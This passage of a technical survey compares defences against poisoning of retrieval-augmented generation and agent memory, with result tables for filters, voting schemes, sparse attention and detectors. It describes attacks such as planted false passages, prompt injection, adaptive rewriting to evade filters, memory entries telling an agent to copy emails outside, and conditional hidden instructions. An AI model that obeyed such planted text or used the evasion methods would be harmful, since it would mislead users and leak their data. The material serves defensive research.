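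Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both methods consistently reduced attack success across two datasets, four attacks and four retrievers. They counted an attack as successful if at least one poisoned document was retrieved, whether or not the generator then gave a wrong answer. The attacks started from randomly chosen, irrelevant documents and added text to make the retriever fetch them. A fluent false article about the right subject has no such added text to dilute or hide, so both methods would probably do little against it. RAGMask may also hide the words that make a genuine document relevant.

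RAGPart's vote has no general guarantee, because the system retrieves several documents. For example, a planted document that ranks fourth on every list still gets into the top five. Retrieving only one document could restore the guarantee, but would make the system much less useful.

### Keeping passages apart inside the generator

The generators in most RAG systems process the prompt from left to right, and the internal representation of each token can draw on every token before it, so one passage can affect how the model represents the next. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* prevents this by letting tokens in a passage draw only on the instructions and on earlier tokens in the same passage. The question and the answer can still draw on everything before them, so the generator can combine facts from several passages in a single run.

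The next table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with ten passages and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. RAGDefender is the filter that estimates how many similar passages an attacker has planted.

| Planted passages | No defence | Sparse attention | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 47% | 24% | 19% | 12% |
| 3 | 55% | 43% | 20% | 14% |

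Sparse attention loses most of its effect when an attacker plants three passages, because the answer still draws on all of them. Adding sparse attention to RAGDefender reduced attack success in every row of the results but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

The paper's explanation is that ordinary attention lets false passages distort the representations of genuine ones. That can't explain the results with one planted passage, because it came after all the genuine ones, and in a model that works from left to right, a passage can't affect the representations of earlier ones. Perhaps the planted passage was more persuasive when it could attend to the genuine ones. The method also worked when the planted passage was at the start or in a random position.

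Sparse attention needs only a small change to the software, but the defender has to control the model's attention, which rules out most commercial models. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, though a short period of fine-tuning restored it. Unlike RobustRAG, sparse attention comes with no guarantee of robustness.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Isolating parts of the data and voting also works for training data. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021 and which helped inspire RAGPart, divides the training examples into $n$ separate parts and trains one classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example doesn't move any of the others. The $n$ classifiers then vote on each new input.

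One added example can affect only one classifier. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for other labels. Each poisoned example can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, cutting the lead of 16 by two. Seven poisoned examples could narrow the vote to 23 to 21, and eight could force a tie. The prediction is therefore safe against seven added examples, whatever they contain. In general, a lead of $L$ votes is safe against fewer than $L/2$ added examples.

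Altering an existing picture can affect two parts of the data, because it may remove an example from one and add a different example to another. The same prediction is therefore safe against only three altered pictures.

The defender can calculate this margin without knowing the correct class label, so it is available for every prediction made after deployment. However, it guarantees only that the poison hasn't changed the vote. If most of the classifiers would have labelled a picture of a fox "cat" even when trained on clean data, the guarantee can hold although the prediction is wrong.

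The protection is also small compared with the attacks in this field. To withstand 500 added pictures, the top class would need to lead by more than 1,000 votes. That requires more than 1,000 classifiers, each trained on fewer than 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, or about five per class. Such classifiers would be inaccurate and would seldom produce so wide a margin.

A vote may still help when its guarantee doesn't apply. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied needed more than 100 poisoned documents. If 250 were split evenly among the training sets of five models, each model would learn from about 50, which is probably too few. But an attacker could plant more, and few developers would train five large language models, each on a fifth of the data, to answer one question.

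### What the defences cost

Getting a separate answer from each subset doesn't multiply the running time by the number of calls. With ten passages, Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system, because each call processes only one passage. Each of ZKIP's calls contains nearly all the passages, but the $k$ leave-one-out runs are independent, so a local model can run them together. The six calls needed when $k$ is five then take about as long as two batches. A customer who pays a provider for each call would still pay for all six.

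In the table, $k$ is the number of retrieved passages and $n$ is the number of separately trained models. Jiao and colleagues measured the times in seconds for GuardRAG, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG on the same hardware. The other times come from different experiments and aren't comparable with each other. A dash means there is no measured time to compare.

| Defence | Extra model calls per query | Extra training or preparation | Measured time | Poison labels needed |
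|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | None | Train a feature extractor and screen the data | About 30 minutes, plus 4 minutes for 50,000 pictures | A few verified poisons |
| EPIC | None | Filter during training | Training took 22 minutes instead of 15 | None |
| Friendly Noise | None | Find noise for each picture | About 1.5 times ordinary training | None |
| Simulated attacks during training | None | Attack every batch | Up to about 11 times ordinary training (estimate) | Synthetic poison |
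| Deep Partition Aggregation | $n-1$ classifier runs | Train $n$ models, each on $1/n$ of the data | – | None |
| FilterRAG | $k$, with a small language model | None | – | Known poison to set the threshold |
| ML-FilterRAG | $k$, with a small language model | Train a classifier | – | Synthetic poison |
| Hardened retriever | None | Fine-tune the retriever and embed the collection again | – | Synthetic poison |
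| Discern-and-Answer | None | About 80 hours of training | 1.2 s per query | Synthetic poison |
| GuardRAG | None, apart from embedding the passages | None | 7.7 s per query | None |
| ZKIP | $k$ ($k+1$ in all) | None | – | None |
| RobustRAG with keywords | $k$ | None | 12.0 s per query | None |
| ReliabilityRAG | $k$, plus up to $k(k-1)/2$ checks by a smaller model | None | 11.3 s per query | None |
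| RAGPart | None, but several searches | Embed the fragments of every document | – | None |
| RAGMask | Many runs of the retriever | None | – | None |
| Sparse attention | None | Optional fine-tuning | – | None |

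## Results against attacks a defence was not built for

Researchers use three tests to argue that a defence copes with new attacks, and papers often do not distinguish them clearly. If a filter was built from PoisonedRAG passages, the easiest test is to run it on PoisonedRAG passages that were not used to build it. A good result shows that the filter did more than memorise its examples, but it is no evidence about other attacks. The hardened retriever in the 2026 RAGuard paper showed no clear benefit even on this test.

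In a harder test, researchers hold out a whole kind of attack until they have finished building, training and tuning the filter. A good result suggests that the filter relies on something several attacks share, though it may still fail against other attacks. Han and colleagues did not run this test on SAGE.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs poison to get past it. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough. Feedback from the filter raised the attack success rate against GuardRAG from 6% to 23%. CamoDocs, an attack from August 2026, is further evidence that attackers adapt to filters.

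### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

The widest comparison on equal terms is *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 attacks against seven defences with the same retriever, the same generator (GPT-4o-mini) and 100 target questions for each category of attack. Seven attacks aim to produce a wrong answer, three to make the system refuse a chosen question, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. For the six refusal attacks, the ASR is the share of questions the system refuses.

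Three of the seven defences are InstructRAG, RobustRAG and perplexity filtering. A fourth, Astute RAG, has the generator write down what it already knows and reconcile this with the passages. A fifth, TrustRAG, deletes tight clusters of similar passages, then uses the generator's own knowledge to settle remaining conflicts. The other two reword the question or filter passages by the size of their embeddings. The table gives the ASR for six of the attacks on Natural Questions.

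| Attack and its aim | No defence | Perplexity | InstructRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, fluent text (wrong answer) | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| Prompt injection (wrong answer) | 94% | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK (wrong answer) | 88% | 89% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| JamInject (refusal) | 85% | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
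| JamOracle (refusal) | 87% | 88% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| AgentPoison (refusal on a trigger) | 99% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 49% | 2% |

Neither the perplexity filter nor the embedding-size filter lowered any attack's success rate by more than two percentage points. TrustRAG kept the success rate at 6% or below for all 13 attacks, but Zhang and colleagues still call its protection limited, and its accuracy under attack was only 67% to 82%.

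InstructRAG and RobustRAG have almost the same average ASR over the 13 attacks, 29% and 27%, but different weaknesses. InstructRAG stopped nearly all the refusal attacks, but attacks meant to produce wrong answers succeeded against it 36% to 62% of the time. Those attacks succeeded 23% to 31% of the time against RobustRAG, but JamInject succeeded against it on 53% of questions. An attacker who knew which defence was in use would choose an attack that works well against it, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

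The results for Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, give an idea of how much the defences themselves harm performance. On Natural Questions, Phantom's passages never reached the generator, and the undefended system answered 99% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 98% with InstructRAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. Rewording the question lowered accuracy to 69% and raised the refusal rate from zero to 30%.

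Most of the attacks were not designed with these defences in mind, and none adapts to them. This makes the benchmark closest to a held-out test, except that PoisonedRAG was already a standard target for RAG defences.

Adding correct passages to the collection reduced attack success more than most of the defences did. When Zhang and colleagues added a moderate number of correct passages about the target questions, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate fell from 62% to 11% without any defence, and a larger addition brought it to 3%. CorruptRAG-AK, which makes each planted passage as persuasive as possible, still succeeded on 50% of questions after the moderate addition and 20% after the larger one. This approach needs no knowledge of the poison, but the defender has to know which subjects to cover.

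### Mixtures of attacks

TrustRAG looks for planted passages that resemble one another, so an attacker might evade it by making the passages in different ways. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ShieldRAG* with three attacks: PoisonedRAG; SentAttack, which tunes sentences so that the retriever ranks a passage higher; and One Shot Dominance, which builds a passage around false evidence and signs of authority. They made each planted passage with one of the three attacks, chosen at random, and all the passages for a question supported the same wrong answer.

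Their own defence, ShieldRAG, gathers new evidence before it answers:

1. It discards retrieved passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. The generator answers from each remaining passage separately.
3. The system searches again using each of these answers, and leaves out the passages it has already used.
4. The generator removes unsupported claims from the new passages, then answers from what is left and from its own knowledge.

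The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. The mixture has five planted passages per question. An attack succeeds only if GPT-4o judges that the reply supports the wrong answer and not the right one.

| Defence | SentAttack | PoisonedRAG | One Shot Dominance | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 93% | 58% | 64% |
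| InstructRAG | 9% | 82% | 24% | 50% |
| RobustRAG | 11% | 76% | 48% | 58% |
| Astute RAG | 2% | 19% | 6% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 0% | 2% | 1% | 5% |

Against an undefended system, the mixture was weaker than PoisonedRAG alone. Against TrustRAG and ShieldRAG, it was stronger than any of the attacks it combined, which testing each attack separately would not have shown. The same happened on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

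ShieldRAG had the lowest ASR against the mixture, but it was no more accurate than a generator with no documents. With five planted passages, it correctly answered 77% of Natural Questions, 57% of HotpotQA and 80% of MS-MARCO, compared with 81%, 56% and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval. Much of the protection may therefore come from what the model learned in training. Mistral-Nemo-12B and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern under single attacks.

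Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on HotpotQA. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts per question to rewrite the planted passages so that their word overlap fell within the filter's limits. The number of planted passages that survived the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 per question, and ASR rose from 20% to 27%. The test used 100 questions, so some of that rise could be chance. The attacker could not see the final answers or aim passages at the second search, and one who could do so might plausibly succeed more often. ShieldRAG also takes nearly five times as long per query as an undefended system.

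### The same detector on another collection

A filter can fail on a familiar attack if the documents around the poison change. *Semantic Chameleon* compares four detectors on 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The attack plants two documents that work together, tuned so that the retriever fetches both for a target question but rarely for ordinary questions. The table gives each detector's best F1 score.

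| What the detector looks for | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the collection's average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that are often retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but are ordinary on a security forum. The last detector depends less on vocabulary. It scores each document by the share of its retrievals that were for sensitive questions, so a document fetched for nine sensitive questions and one ordinary question would score 0.9. It needs a list of sensitive questions but no labelled poison.

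The direction of these results is plausible, but the size of the effects is uncertain because there were only nine attacks per collection. The paper also calls the rare-word detector nearly random on the security forum, which conflicts with its report that the detector caught 67% of the poison there with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The paper's main defence is a hybrid retriever, which adds a keyword score to the usual embedding score. In 50 attacks on the forum, the retriever fetched both planted documents 19 times when it used embeddings alone and never when it used the hybrid score. Inserting keywords into the poison did not help the attacker in any of 25 configurations, but these results alone do not establish that the defence is robust.

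An adaptive attack tuned the planted documents for both scores at once, and the hybrid retriever fetched both documents in all 25 trials. When success also required the documents to stay out of most ordinary searches, 20% to 44% of the attacks succeeded. The paper compares this range with the earlier 38% (19 of 50), but that figure ignores ordinary searches. On the stricter measure, only 6% of the original attacks succeeded against embeddings alone, so the adaptive attack did better against the defence than the original did without it. Part of the difference may come from the smaller collection in the adaptive test, a sample of 2,000 documents, where a planted document has fewer others to outrank.

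This study used some of the newest generators. When the planted documents were already in the prompt, the attack succeeded in seven of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. Newer models are evidently still vulnerable, although 15 scenarios are too few to rank them reliably.

### What the attack success rate conceals

A defence changes some answers for the better and others for the worse, and ASR shows only the net effect. *Prevented is Not Protected* separates the two by recording four answers to each question: with and without poison, and with and without the defence. Let $P$ be the share of poisoned questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and $J$ the share on which it introduces that answer. The net reduction is

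$$N = P - J.$$

One test ran an adapted version of TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question and Llama-3-8B as the generator. The defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies but introduced it in 20 others, so the attack success rate stayed at 60%.

That result, in which TrustRAG looked useless, depends on counting any reply that contains the attacker's answer as a successful attack. When the researchers read the 40 changed pairs, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, classified the undefended system as endorsing the false answer on 35 questions and TrustRAG as endorsing it on 11.

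The judge agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 replies for which it gave a definite verdict, but it was unsure about many others. It could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 unpoisoned HotpotQA questions were correct, so it remains unclear how much TrustRAG worsens answers for ordinary users. The judge's verdicts did show that one defence, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61%.

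The same paper shows that a detector can fail when only the amount of poison changes. Two detectors measured how unevenly the retrieval scores of the five passages were spread, with cut-offs meant to flag about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that planted one passage per question, but neither caught any of the 96 that planted five. One planted passage can stand out from four genuine ones, but five planted passages have similar scores. One of the detectors failed in the same way with Mistral-7B as the generator.

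Another test used planted passages meant to mislead only in combination with honest ones. Suppose an honest passage names a company's founder and a planted one gives the founder a false birthplace. A generator asked where the company's founder was born can reach the attacker's answer only by combining the two passages. A leave-one-out filter would have trouble here, because removing either passage makes the false answer disappear.

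Such attacks rarely worked as intended. With Llama-3-8B, the attacker's answer appeared for 27 of 311 questions. In 17 of these, a planted passage alone was enough, and only seven required both kinds of passage. No such cases occurred with Llama-3.1-70B, although ordinary PoisonedRAG passages still worked against that model. These results show a gap in current tests more than they show a serious threat.

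### A detector that ranked attacks backwards

Some AI agents keep a memory between sessions. An attacker can poison it with a false rule, such as an instruction to copy emails to an outside address, which the agent looks up and follows in a later session. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) trained a detector on the log of the agent's actions. The main clue was a memory lookup followed by a sent email.

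The measure was AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that the detector scores a random successful attack higher than a random failed one. At 0, every failed attack scores higher than every successful one.

Leong trained the detector on eight language models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. The AUC was 1.000 for six models and 0.000 for one, qwq:32b. That model's successful attacks came when a defence had removed the memory-lookup tool and the model found the attacker's address through document retrieval instead. The clue the detector relied on was therefore missing from the successful attacks but present in some of the failed ones. This reversed the detector's ranking, which changing the cut-off cannot correct.

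The perfect scores come from comparing successful attacks with failed ones. Ordinary sessions also contain memory lookups followed by emails, and on those sessions the detector's false-positive rate was 25% to 58%. Leong concludes that the detector is not fit for deployment. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that a detector of poisoned memory caught 40% of one attack and 20% of another.

### A detector that carried over, at one length

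Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied a related kind of planted text: instructions hidden in a document that an agent should follow only when a condition is met, such as the user saying "thanks". Their detector, DeFuse, scores overlapping 15-word windows and gives the document its highest window score. They trained it on synthetic prompts of this kind and on Enron emails, then used other Enron emails to set a cut-off that flags about 5% of clean ones.

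With the same cut-off, DeFuse caught every planted prompt in four new collections of documents truncated to 100 words, and wrongly flagged 5.5% to 8.5% of the clean documents. But when documents were left at full length, it flagged 46% of clean Wikipedia articles and 84% of clean government reports.

The main cause is the number of windows. If each clean window has a chance $p$ of triggering a false alarm, and the windows are independent, a document with $N$ windows has a false-positive rate of

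$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

A typical Enron email has 38 windows, so setting the false-positive rate on these emails to 5% gives $p \approx 0.00135$. A typical government report has 1,335 windows, so the formula predicts a rate of about 84%, which matches the observed rate. For Wikipedia it predicts 23%, half the actual rate. The rate was 18% on C4, whose web pages are about as long as the emails. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain everything, though a few very long pages could account for some of the excess.

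DeFuse still ranked planted prompts above clean documents almost perfectly at every length, with an AUC of at least 0.994. A defender could correct much of the problem by using clean documents alone to set separate cut-offs for different document lengths.

To test DeFuse on unseen prompts, Szczepaniak and colleagues divided the sentence patterns, condition words, triggers and instructions into separate training and test pools. DeFuse caught 88% of prompts built from the test pools, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%, which is good evidence that it can handle new wording. However, the test prompts had the same conditional structure and range of malicious aims as the training prompts, so the experiment was closer to a test on new examples than a test on a held-out attack. The researchers did not test DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to evade it.

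They also retrained existing detectors on labelled examples of these prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, retraining raised the share of these prompts that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught from 53% to 88%. The attack succeeded 34% of the time against an undefended agent based on Llama-3.3-70B, 23% of the time when the original Prompt Guard 2 screened what the agent read, and 7.5% of the time when the retrained version did. DeFuse did better than Prompt Guard 2 on the fixed set of documents, but when it screened the agent's reading at a similarly strict setting, the attack succeeded 26% of the time. Loosening DeFuse's cut-off to allow 5% false positives reduced this to 3%. Labelled examples of the attack helped detectors stop it, but the choice of cut-off mattered just as much.

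### Designing a fair test

A fair test would hold out whole kinds of attack. For example, researchers with four kinds (fluent false passages, word-swapped passages, altered genuine passages and hidden instructions) could tune a defence on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each kind had been held out once. They should also vary the number of planted passages and mix kinds of attack, since both changes defeated defences that had done well on single attacks.

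Researchers should fix every threshold before they see results on the held-out attack. They can set the thresholds using clean documents, provided these match the length and subject of the documents the system will process.

The adaptive attacker should know how the defence works and have a stated budget, such as ten rewrites per passage. One weak attempt is not enough to test a defence, as the failed keyword attack on the hybrid retriever shows. Results at several budgets would show how quickly the protection weakens as the budget grows.

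Alongside attack success rate, researchers should report how much clean data the defence deletes and how accurate the system is when nobody attacks it. For RAG, they should add the generator's accuracy without documents and include questions it cannot answer without them. Otherwise a defence could score well by ignoring the document collection. They should also test current generators, since most of these studies used small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B.

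If a filter learns from labelled poison, researchers could run the held-out test on two versions of it, one built with the labels and one built from clean data alone. At the same false-positive rate, the difference in recall would measure how much the labels help against an attack they do not cover.
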